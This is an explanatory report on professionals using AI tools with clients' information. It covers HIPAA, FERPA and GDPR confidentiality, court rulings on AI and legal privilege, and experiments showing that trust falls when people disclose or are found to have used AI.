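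Northeastern also offers instructors a sentence they can put in the syllabus to tell students that AI helped make some of the course materials and that the instructor has reviewed and edited all such content for accuracy. Students would still not know which materials AI helped make. In Arrowood's course, the claim that the instructor had reviewed the content would have been untrue.

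## What happens to a client's secrets when a professional enters them into an AI tool?

Text that a professional types into an AI tool usually goes to the company that runs the tool. The company may store the text, train its models on it, or have to give it to a court. In American health care, HIPAA limits which companies may receive a patient's information, but it generally doesn't require the doctor or therapist to tell the patient that AI was involved. Lawyers and teachers have their own confidentiality rules, and European law gives clients a stronger right to learn who has received their information.

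### Which professionals does HIPAA cover?

HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert health data from one format to another) and many health care providers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists doctors, psychologists and dentists among the providers, but the law covers them only if they send information electronically as part of a transaction for which HHS has set a standard. Psychiatric News' *Brief HIPAA Glossary* lists these transactions, and most involve a health plan, as when a provider submits a claim or checks whether a patient is eligible for coverage.

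A therapist whose clients all pay her directly may never carry out such a transaction. In that case HIPAA doesn't apply to her, even if she keeps her notes on a laptop and emails her clients. HIPAA also doesn't cover a practice that handles claims only by paper and telephone, according to Missouri State University's *HIPAA Privacy Rule directly regulates only 'Covered Entities'*. But it does cover a provider who pays a billing company to send electronic claims for her, as the University of Arizona points out.

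State law and their professions' codes still require cash-only therapists to keep clients' information confidential, but these therapists don't have to follow HIPAA's rules on contracts with software companies or on notifying clients of a breach. A client can't easily tell whether those rules apply to her therapist, since a cash-only practice may hand out much the same privacy forms as other practices.

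### What does it protect?

Protected health information is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. A name counts when it appears on a clinic's patient list, but not when it appears in a phone book. The information can be written, electronic or spoken, so a client's remarks during a session can count.

A provider who hires an outside company to handle this information needs a business associate agreement, a written contract that states what the company will do and commits it to protecting the information as required under HIPAA. The company also becomes directly answerable to the government for some violations. An AI company that receives patients' information to draft a doctor's letters or write up visits would normally need such a contract.

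Psychotherapy notes get extra protection, but the category is narrow. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* limits it to notes that a mental health professional makes about the conversation in a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. Session times, test results, prescriptions, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms or progress don't count. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them to treat the client, but most other uses and releases require the client's signed authorization.

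This category covers a therapist's private notes but not the progress notes that an ambient scribe usually writes for the client's chart, even if they repeat what she said about her marriage. The exception for treatment covers the therapist's own use of the private notes, but it is less clear that it covers sending them to an AI company, even one under contract. A cautious therapist would get the client's authorization first, and the client would then learn where the notes were going.

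### A session summary without the client's name

Suppose a therapist covered by HIPAA wants advice on a case and pastes this summary into a consumer chatbot: "Client, 46, is the fire chief in Millbrook. Panic attacks since the silo fire on March 3. Hiding them from his wife, Dana." She has left out his name and believes the summary is anonymous.

HIPAA stops restricting health information once a provider has properly de-identified it. Under safe harbor, one of two methods HHS describes, the provider removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and voice prints. The provider also removes places smaller than a state, except for some three-digit ZIP codes, and everything but the year from dates that relate directly to the patient.

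The summary fails because it includes the town, the date and Dana's name. Replacing the name with initials wouldn't fix it, because HHS doesn't allow parts of identifiers either. The man's age can stay, since only ages over 89 must be removed.

Suppose the therapist removes all three and writes only that the fire happened in 2026. "Fire chief" is still a problem, because the last item on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record describes him as the current president of a state university. There are many fire chiefs, but few had a silo fire that year, and the local paper probably covered the fire.

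Safe harbor's second condition is that the provider has no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from the remaining information. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge. A provider can still meet this condition if she has heard that researchers can sometimes re-identify records. But this therapist knows that the fire was in the news. If she realises that this detail could identify her client, the summary is still protected health information.

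She could cut the description further, to a man in his forties who works in emergency services, has had panic attacks since a fire and is hiding them from his wife. That would probably count as de-identified, but it leaves out that he is in charge of other firefighters, which may be what she most needed advice about. HHS acknowledges that de-identification can make information less useful, and a therapist who wants a chatbot's help because she is stuck has a reason to put the details back. She may also reveal them over several questions in the same chat.

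The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find, and document the analysis showing, that there is only a very small risk the expected recipient could identify the patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. A hospital preparing 50,000 records for researchers can pay for this, but a therapist with one summary and ten minutes before her next client won't. Her own feeling that the text seems anonymous doesn't count as expert determination.

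### When does the client have to be told about a breach?

The first version of the summary was protected health information, and the therapist sent it to a chatbot company that had not signed a business associate agreement. HIPAA lets providers consult one another about a patient without the patient's permission, but a chatbot isn't a health care provider. Sending the summary therefore broke the privacy rules.

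eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* sets out what follows. The law presumes that a release of this kind is a breach unless the provider can show a low probability that it compromised the information. She has to consider at least four factors:

- **The information.** The summary describes a mental health problem, and anyone who searched for Millbrook's fire chief could find his name.
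- **The recipient.** An AI company without a contract has no HIPAA duties towards this client.
- **Whether anyone acquired or viewed it.** The company's servers received the text, although perhaps no employee read it.
- **How far she has reduced the risk.** She can delete the chat and ask the company to confirm that it has erased the text.

The therapist has some room to argue that the release was not a breach if no employee read the text and the company promptly confirms that the text has been erased. But her client is easy to identify, and the company had no HIPAA duty to protect his information. She has the burden of proof, so she must treat the release as a breach if she can't make her case. The rules exclude some accidents, such as a release to someone who could not reasonably have kept the information, but chatbot companies ordinarily keep what users type.

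She must then write to the client without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. In the letter, she has to explain in plain language what happened, what types of information were involved, how he can protect himself and what she is doing about it. She could hardly explain what happened without mentioning the chatbot. She also has to record the breach and report it to HHS after the end of the year, or sooner if it affects 500 or more people.

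The 60 days start when the provider knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A therapist who works alone is the provider, so the time probably starts as soon as she understands what she did. In a large clinic, the knowledge of the person who committed the breach doesn't count as the clinic's knowledge. If an employee keeps quiet about his ChatGPT account, the clinic's 60 days may not start until a colleague finds out or should have found out, so the client could wait much longer for a letter than if the employee had told the clinic.

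### The same summary under a proper contract

Now suppose the therapist's clinic has a business associate agreement with an AI company. She pastes in the full summary, adds the client's name and asks for help planning the next session. This is usually lawful, as long as the contract covers the task and the text doesn't come from her separate psychotherapy notes. Because there is no breach, the client doesn't receive a breach notice.

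HHS explains that health care providers may use and release protected health information for treatment, payment and health care operations without the patient's authorization. Operations include administration, quality checks and customer service. Providers may choose to ask patients for consent, and may design the process however they like.

HIPAA gives the client some other rights, but none of them requires his provider to tell him that software helped plan his therapy. The provider must give him a privacy notice describing how it may use and release his information, but the notice can cover an AI company in general language about outside services. He can ask the provider to restrict what it does with his information, but the provider can refuse. For uses such as administration, the provider must also limit the information to the minimum necessary, so it shouldn't send his whole chart to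 an AI tool to produce an appointment reminder.

HIPAA therefore controls where the client's information goes, and has little to do with whether a person or an AI wrote what he receives. A clinic's AI tool may comply with HIPAA even if the clinic has never told its patients about it. Under the law, a client is most likely to hear about the AI when his therapist used a tool that doesn't comply. About 13 percent of AI-using psychologists in the National Register's survey had entered protected health information into an AI tool. It is impossible to say how many of them broke the law without knowing their contracts with the AI vendors.

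The contract is worth reading carefully because it can authorise the company to de-identify patients' information, and HIPAA doesn't restrict information once it is de-identified. A company could then truthfully promise never to train its models on protected health information and still train them on de-identified therapy notes.

HHS changed the HIPAA privacy rule in 2026, almost six years after first proposing the changes, according to Alder (2026) in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. The new rule takes effect on January 19, 2027. GAO's December 2026 report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, describes its purpose as better access and coordination of care. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, online fee lists and easier sharing with social services. Neither Alder nor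 Pennic mentions a duty to tell patients about AI. Faster access to records might help a patient who suspects that software wrote her notes, but only if the record shows that it did.

Providers had to revise their privacy notices by February 16, 2026, because of new rules on drug and alcohol treatment records, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Updated HIPAA Privacy Notices Required*.

### What AI companies keep

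A chatbot company may store a conversation, train a model on it, or pass it to someone else. Turning off training, where the product allows it, doesn't stop the company from storing the conversation. A deleted chat may also remain on the company's servers for a time.

Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy became evidence a year later in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*. According to Rakoff (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the policy that it collected both what users typed into its chatbot, Claude, and what Claude answered, and that it used this data for training. Anthropic also reserved the right to give personal data to third parties, including government regulators, and to share it in connection with lawsuits even without a subpoena. Companies often revise their terms, so a professional who checked them last year may be relying on promises that no longer apply.

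Courts can also order an AI company to keep chats it would normally delete. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times sought chat records that might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had erased. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not OpenAI's enterprise and education products, or business customers whose contracts provided for no retention. A therapist who pasted a client summary into a consumer account that June and deleted it an hour later could not have relied on the deletion. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats ended that September.

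In January 2026, a judge in the same litigation upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats. Rakoff quotes the decision's reasoning that users don't have substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily shared with a platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. This reasoning makes some sense for people who type in their own secrets, but it applies poorly when a therapist types in a client's, because the client didn't choose to share anything with OpenAI. She also can't object to the release of a chat she doesn't know exists.

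A paid account isn't necessarily a safe one for health information:

| Product | What limits the company's use of the text | May a therapist covered by HIPAA enter identifiable information? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, free or paid | The company's public terms and any privacy settings | No |
| Business account without a business associate agreement | A commercial contract, which may forbid training | No |
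| Tool with a business associate agreement | The agreement and HIPAA itself | Yes, for the tasks it covers |
| Model running only on the therapist's computer | No outside company receives the text | Yes, if the computer is properly secured |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. A company's promise not to train on customers' data addresses one privacy concern, but it doesn't replace the contract that HIPAA requires.

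### Lawyers and "self-learning" tools

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is implicitly authorised to do the work, or an exception applies. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to this information. The rule covers everything the lawyer learns in connection with the case, from any source, so it is broader than HIPAA's category of health information. Unlike HIPAA, it has no list of identifiers to remove. A lawyer may discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is.

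Implied authority allows a lawyer to use email or an outside copying service without asking the client each time. Lawyers have relied on similar reasoning for online storage. A critical Lawfare article on the Heppner case cites the ABA's Formal Opinion 477R and argues that privileged files kept in the cloud don't lose their protection if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential.

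Unlike an online storage service, a self-learning AI tool might draw on a client's settlement offer when someone else asks what similar cases are worth. The ABA requires informed consent for the use of such tools. Opinion 512 extends the concern to tools that only one firm uses, because the tool could carry information between two lawyers whose clients have opposing interests, even if the firm has promised to keep their files apart.

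Under the consent requirement, legal clients hear about a self-learning tool before their information goes into it, a protection HIPAA doesn't give patients. If the lawyer uses a secure product that doesn't learn from its users, the confidentiality rule may not require the lawyer to tell the client, and any duty to mention the AI comes from the separate duty to communicate.

### Do chatbots destroy legal privilege?

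The duty of confidentiality limits what a lawyer may reveal, while attorney-client privilege prevents courts, prosecutors and opponents from demanding what a client and lawyer said to each other in confidence. Sharing those communications with an outsider can end the privilege. Two rulings have addressed AI and privilege, but one concerned a client's use of a chatbot and the other a legal adviser's.

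Prosecutors charged the client, Bradley Heppner, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers had not suggested he do. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him. Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in February 2026 that the government could read them.

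Rakoff gave three reasons why the privilege didn't apply: Claude isn't a lawyer, the conversations weren't confidential given Anthropic's policy, and Heppner didn't use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Rakoff thought the third was perhaps a closer question than the other two. Heppner later gave the results to his lawyers, but because he had acted on his own, the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an outside expert who helps with a case. Rakoff also rejected a separate protection for work that lawyers prepare for litigation, again because Heppner had acted on his own.

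Some of the information Heppner typed into Claude came from his lawyers. Rakoff held that even if it had been privileged, sharing it with Claude and Anthropic gave up the privilege, as sharing it with any other third party would. That reasoning could also apply to a lawyer who pastes a client's confidences into the same consumer product, but the decision doesn't settle that case. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that people overstate the ruling when they say that using AI automatically gives up privilege. The privilege also belongs to the client, and Heppner himself chose to use Claude. A client whose lawyer used it secretly could argue that she never chose to give up the privilege.

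Other judges may disagree with Rakoff. A week before his written opinion, the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner AI Privilege 2026* attributes the difference partly to her having no lawyer and partly to the court's view of AI as a tool rather than a person. Lawfare objects that Rakoff decided the matter on the wording of a privacy policy, when courts usually consider whether someone took reasonable care to keep information private.

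The British case is closer to undisclosed AI mediation, because the adviser himself used ChatGPT. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerned Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser who had cited a court case that didn't exist. When the judges questioned him, he said he had also put emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded the government's decision letters to get summaries for clients. His firm had regarded summarising the letters as an administrative task. He now accepted that this was a data breach and said he would inform the clients, who would learn of it because of an unrelated mistake, the false citation.

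The tribunal said that uploading such material to an "open source" tool like ChatGPT placed it on the internet in the public domain, breached confidentiality and gave up privilege. It recommended Microsoft Copilot as a "closed" tool for summaries. The judges didn't need these remarks to decide whether to refer Mohammed, who had already reported himself, to his regulator over the false citation.

The description of ChatGPT is also inaccurate. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that it is a proprietary service, and Fields's *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* questions the statement about the public domain. A letter pasted into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, where strangers can't simply look it up. The law firm Goodwin (2026) more sensibly reads the tribunal as separating tools that keep and use uploads from tools whose contracts prevent it. Even on that reading, a brand name alone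 doesn't show which kind a tool is. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot in both consumer and business versions.

### Schools and European law

HIPAA mostly doesn't apply to the student information American schools hold, because its definition of protected health information excludes education records covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Under FERPA, a school generally needs written consent from a parent, or from a student who is 18 or at university, before it releases identifiable information from those records. A school can share records without consent with a company doing work that school staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how the company uses the records. An AI grading tool that the district has under contract may qualify, but a teacher's personal chatbot account almost certainly doesn't, because the school has no control over it.

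As with HIPAA, parents are less likely to hear about an approved tool than an unapproved one. FERPA protects the records that a school maintains, which may not yet include an essay that a pupil has just handed in. A teacher who pastes in the essay without a name may therefore be acting lawfully, but probably isn't if they add the pupil's grades and learning difficulties.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, covers therapists, lawyers and schools, however the client pays. British law is very similar. A professional needs a legal ground for using personal data, a stronger one for health data, and a contract with any company that processes the data for her. Information remains personal if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR has no list of 18 identifiers to remove, so the fire chief's therapist couldn't rely on having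 deleted particular words.

GDPR also requires organisations to tell people why their data is used and who receives it. Organisations may name only categories of recipient, so a clinic can write "IT providers" without saying that one of them is an AI company. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who request their data can generally learn who the recipients actually are. If OpenAI is on the list, a client has good reason to suspect that her therapist used ChatGPT, though she still won't know which of his messages it wrote.

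## How do clients react when they learn that AI was used?

People usually think somewhat less of a message and its sender when they learn that AI helped write it. Most experiments have found that trust or satisfaction falls when the same message is labelled as AI-assisted. This fall, called the disclosure penalty, is often modest. But participants mainly judged strangers in invented situations, and were usually told about the AI straight away. Hope and Declan found out by accident that therapists they relied on had been using AI, an experience that is much harder to reproduce in an online survey.

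### The Duke survey

Some of the most detailed evidence about patients comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked the health system's patient advisory committee to rate invented exchanges between patients and clinicians. Of the committee's 2,511 members, 1,455 responded.

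Each exchange began with a patient's message about a prescription refill, a side effect, or a scan that might show cancer. The reply came either from a team of physicians or from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whose drafts physicians checked and barely changed. The reply carried a notice that a human had written it, a notice that AI had, or no notice. This made 18 combinations of topic, author and notice, and each member received three of them over three weeks. Some notices were deliberately false, such as an AI label on a physician's reply, so that the researchers could measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the wording.

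Members preferred the AI's wording. On a five-point scale, they rated its replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed.

The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 points compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17). The average would fall by about 0.13 if one reader in eight rated the reply a full point lower and the other seven didn't change their ratings. Most members were satisfied with or without a label: 78 percent with the AI label, 81 percent with no label and 82 percent with the human label. Replies written by physicians were less popular but still satisfied 75.6 percent.

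The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the reply, so it is reasonable to add the two effects. An honestly labeled AI draft would then score about 0.2 points higher than a physician's reply with no label. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that health systems should tell patients when AI is used, and that the risk of dissatisfaction should not prevent this.

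In a follow-up survey, 893 members ranked five ways of wording the notice. A third put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This wording names the doctor as the author and doesn't use the term AI. The researchers didn't test whether it would reduce the penalty.

The labels were randomly assigned, so the label itself very probably caused the drop in satisfaction. Replies with no label did about as well as those with a human label, which may mean that readers assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. Hancock and colleagues presumed the same in 2020, but the Duke team didn't ask members who they thought had written the replies.

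The survey is weaker evidence of how patients react in practice. Its respondents had volunteered to advise a hospital, and they were older, better educated and more often white than the members who didn't respond. None was waiting for the result of her own scan or had known "Dr. T." for years. They rated single replies, and the researchers didn't ask whether they would trust the doctor less or look for another one. The label's effect was no larger for the cancer scan than for the refill, but a hypothetical scan may not frighten people as a real one would. The survey also dates from late 2023, when hospitals had only begun to use these tools.

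### Feeling heard

Some messages have to comfort clients as well as inform them. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared replies from people and from AI, with and without accurate labels. The AI's replies generally seemed more supportive, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC, the researchers' university. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, so the label's effect roughly offset the advantage of the AI's wording.

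*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that another participant was writing theirs and told others that an AI was. Participants who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic.

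Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap in this study was 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 participants and a newer model, and still found a gap, of 0.47.

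Rubin and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought AI had helped with the supposedly human replies. Those who suspected more help felt less empathy and support from the replies. This comes closest to undisclosed AI use, because the client believes a person is writing but has doubts about who chose the words. It is weaker evidence than the label experiments because the suspicions weren't randomly assigned. A reply that feels cold might make the reader suspect AI, rather than the other way round. Zhao found a similar tendency in a smaller sample, but it wasn't statistically significant.

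The same reversal appeared when people rated therapy transcripts. Once readers learned who had produced each one, they rated the human transcripts much higher for empathy, professionalism and even factual correctness, according to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, reports that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI. They still prefer human empathy, even if they sometimes have to wait for it.

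The penalty doesn't always outweigh the better wording. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside raters preferred AI's replies even when they knew AI had written them. But the replies were addressed to someone else, so the raters could admire the wording without wondering whether anyone cared about them.

### Doctors who say they use AI

The label can also affect what people think of the professional. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. One group's advertisement didn't mention AI, while the other three groups' advertisements said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

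| What the advertisement said about AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Used for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Used for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, with effect sizes between 0.16 and 0.41 on Cohen's scale, and willingness to book an appointment fell most. The differences between the three uses of AI were not statistically significant, even though software that handles a clinic's paperwork need not affect the medical advice.

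An advertisement is an unusual place to learn about a doctor's software. Readers who know nothing else about the doctor may give the mention of AI more weight than an existing patient would, and may wonder why the doctor is boasting about it.

In an earlier study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), the same researchers gave people identical medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". Readers found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels, but rated it more empathic and more reliable under the human label, with effects of 0.26 to 0.29. The combined label did no better than AI alone. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty in an experiment with 547 participants, whether AI had written the messages entirely or only helped with them.

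These results are discouraging for clinics that hope to reassure patients by mentioning the clinician's part. However, a bare "human + AI" label could mean that a doctor rewrote the whole draft or only glanced at it before sending it.

### Admitting AI use and being exposed

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, trust fell when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20 percent less, and investors trusted firms that disclosed it in their advertisements 18 percent less. The researchers also tested a scenario in which a job applicant had used AI for a cover letter.

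Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. People who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy reacted less strongly, according to the summary in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026).

Trust fell further if someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* describes a dilemma in which a person can admit using AI and risk a backlash, or keep quiet and risk a worse one. Honesty isn't necessarily the safer choice for someone's reputation, though. Suppose a therapist loses 16 points of trust if she admits using AI and 24 (an invented figure) if she is exposed. If she cared only about her reputation, she would do better to keep quiet unless the chance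 of exposure was above two in three. That chance rises with every message she sends, so silence is riskier in a long relationship than in a single exchange.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) compared early disclosure of AI use with later revelation in an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants. Telling readers at the start made the message less credible, and they retained 17 percent less of its information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI afterwards found the source much less trustworthy and transparent. Few people have a personal relationship with a public health agency, as they might with a professional, but the distinction between damage to the message and damage to the sender is useful for understanding angry clients.

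Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People assume that professionals do their own work, and disclosing AI use contradicts that assumption. Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three judgments. Typicality is whether such work is normally done this way. Commitment is whether the person is making an effort and taking responsibility, and authenticity is whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgment. They propose that people quickly notice something unusual and then question the person's commitment and authenticity.

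To test this, the researchers asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them its director's dismissal letter to a colleague. Half were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the rest (Cohen's d = 0.46). Their ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity were also lower, in a pattern that fits the proposed sequence.

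Random assignment shows that the disclosure lowered these ratings. It can't show that doubts about typicality caused the other doubts, because the researchers measured these judgments but didn't vary them independently. A dismissal letter is also an unusually cold use of ChatGPT. If the theory is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of professional work. Zhao's replication in late 2025 showed no sign of this, but it tested replies credited entirely to AI, which people may never get used to.

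### Can open use of AI improve a professional's standing?

In September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues reported an experiment in which open use of AI made a professional look better. They showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. Depending on the video, the technician checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI for help, or worked while an AI monitored the scan automatically. In half of the videos, he made two errors and corrected them. Every scan ended successfully, and the AI was never wrong.

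Participants rated the technician's expertise at an average of 4.61 when he used the book, 4.99 when he asked the AI and 5.71 when the AI monitored him automatically. The rating for automatic monitoring was significantly higher than the other two. The researchers detected no significant difference between asking the AI and using the book.

The researchers then combined these results with data from 157 people in a similar experiment on academic advising, which they considered lower-stakes. The advisers' expertise ratings stayed between 5.67 and 5.87 whether or not they used AI. In both settings, errors damaged the human expert's standing, even when AI had caught them, while trust in the AI changed little.

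The results suggest that patients may welcome AI as a safety check when a mistake could be serious. But the two experiments differed in more than the stakes, since the advising study was interactive and the medical participants only watched a video. The comparison may also have favored the AI, because a technician who keeps consulting a reference book may look less expert than one who works unaided.

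The AI also did a different job from AI that drafts portal messages. It checked a procedure in plain view and wrote nothing that the patient might mistake for the technician's own words. A patient could reasonably want software to watch for a missed blood clot and still object to it writing her doctor's words of sympathy. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare these uses.

### Clients who already know the professional

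Schilke and Reimann studied first impressions of strangers, and they acknowledge that their results may not hold in established relationships. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a focus-group study, patients generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some saw AI use as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. One said they would probably think more highly of such a doctor, depending on what the software was for. Participants who had known their doctors for a long time tended to trust them whatever tools the doctors used.

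These patients were predicting how they would react to a tool that helps with clinical work. They hadn't discovered that their doctor had used AI to write to them. Familiarity might make a client more forgiving in that case too, or it might make the discovery hurt more. Hope had confided in a therapist about her trouble trusting people, and her reaction was probably much stronger than a stranger's would have been.

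Evidence from real conversations is scarce. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of a crisis helpline, found markedly better outcomes when counsellors acknowledged clients' suspicions and reassured them than when counsellors avoided the subject. Koko also involved real people in distress, but it is not a clean test of disclosure because it is unclear what they had understood beforehand.

### Why does learning about AI lower trust?

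Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same client.

A client who learns that AI drafted a long letter may conclude that the professional spent little time on it. Schilke and Reimann's participants saw the director who used ChatGPT as less committed to his job. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment by Rae in which readers considered writers labelled as AI users less qualified and less hard-working, but trusted the quality of the text just as much.

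Farooq and colleagues argue that a bare AI label hides the effort of reviewing a draft from the recipient. They cite Buell and Norton, who found that customers think better of a service if they can see the work behind it. A teacher might spend 20 minutes correcting AI feedback and get no credit for it. But if hidden effort were the whole explanation, a statement that a human had reviewed the text should help a good deal. In the Arizona experiments, it didn't prevent the drop. Readers may not have believed the statement, or may not have counted review as real work.

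Learning that AI was used can make people doubt a message's sincerity. A condolence message is supposed to show that the sender is sorry, but a chatbot can write one for a sender who feels nothing. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the AI label's effect. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and care, while the drop for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant.

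This is some of the best evidence that people judge sincerity separately from competence. If they only thought AI was bad at the task, they would presumably have marked down its understanding just as much. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns that messages may stop seeming sincere at all as people begin to assume that AI writes all of them. Clients might then doubt even a therapist who writes every word herself.

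Clients may doubt whether a professional who uses AI could manage without it. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, 81.1 percent were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too heavily on AI. For a complex diagnosis, 62.8 percent said they would most trust a doctor working from expertise alone, and 26.7 percent said they would most trust one who diagnosed first and then consulted AI.

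Doubts about competence don't fully explain the results of the advertising experiment by Reis and colleagues. Using AI for paperwork reveals little about a doctor's medical skill, yet it lowered the doctor's ratings for trustworthiness and empathy more than it lowered the rating for competence. The ultrasound experiment also shows that AI can make a professional seem more expert. However, its participants had watched the technician work, while readers of an advertisement had to imagine how the doctor used the software.

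A client may care more about the privacy of her own message than about who wrote the reply. Quinn's first question about her therapist's note-taking tool was whether her words would go to the cloud. Reis and colleagues mention data protection as a possible reason for their results, but they didn't test it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of privacy concerns. The Duke committee members read about invented patients, so their own privacy was not at risk. Researchers could give two groups the same AI-written reply with the same AI label, then tell one group that the software ran entirely on the clinic's computers and the other that an outside company had processed the patient's message. If privacy matters, the second group should react worse.

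**A sense of deception.** The client may object less to the AI than to having been misled about it. *AI-washing* (2025) tested this with about 400 people, who learned whether a firm said it used AI and whether it really did. They then rated how betrayed they felt:

| | The firm used AI | The firm didn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm said it used AI | 5.06 | 5.20 |
| The firm said it didn't | 5.51 | 4.37 |

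People felt far more betrayed by firms that used AI and denied it than by firms that truthfully said they hadn't used it, a difference of 1.14 points and a large effect (0.85). Firms that admitted using AI also made people feel more betrayed than the honest non-users did, by 0.69 points, which leaves 0.45 points for the lie. This rough arithmetic suggests that deception adds to an existing dislike of AI.

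By contrast, people did not feel significantly more betrayed when a firm falsely claimed to use AI than when the claim was true. They apparently minded most when a firm used AI but said that humans had done the work. The firms in the experiment made explicit statements, whereas therapists and doctors who use AI without telling clients mostly say nothing either way, so their clients may feel less deceived. But clients expect more honesty from a therapist than from a company.

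### Small penalties and angry clients

A small average penalty of 0.13 points can hide strong reactions from a few people, such as a client who feels betrayed or a student who changes universities. In the Duke survey, 82 percent of ratings were favourable with a human label and 78 percent with an AI label. If the same gap held in a clinic that sent 1,000 such messages, 40 fewer patients would be satisfied. Most of the 40 might be mildly disappointed and a few furious. The furious patients are more likely to complain or talk to a reporter than the hundreds who don't mind.

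The Duke members also learned about the AI as they read the reply, so they never had a mistaken belief about how it was written. Hope had expected her therapist's own words, so her experience was closer to exposure, which damaged trust more than admission did in the Arizona experiments.

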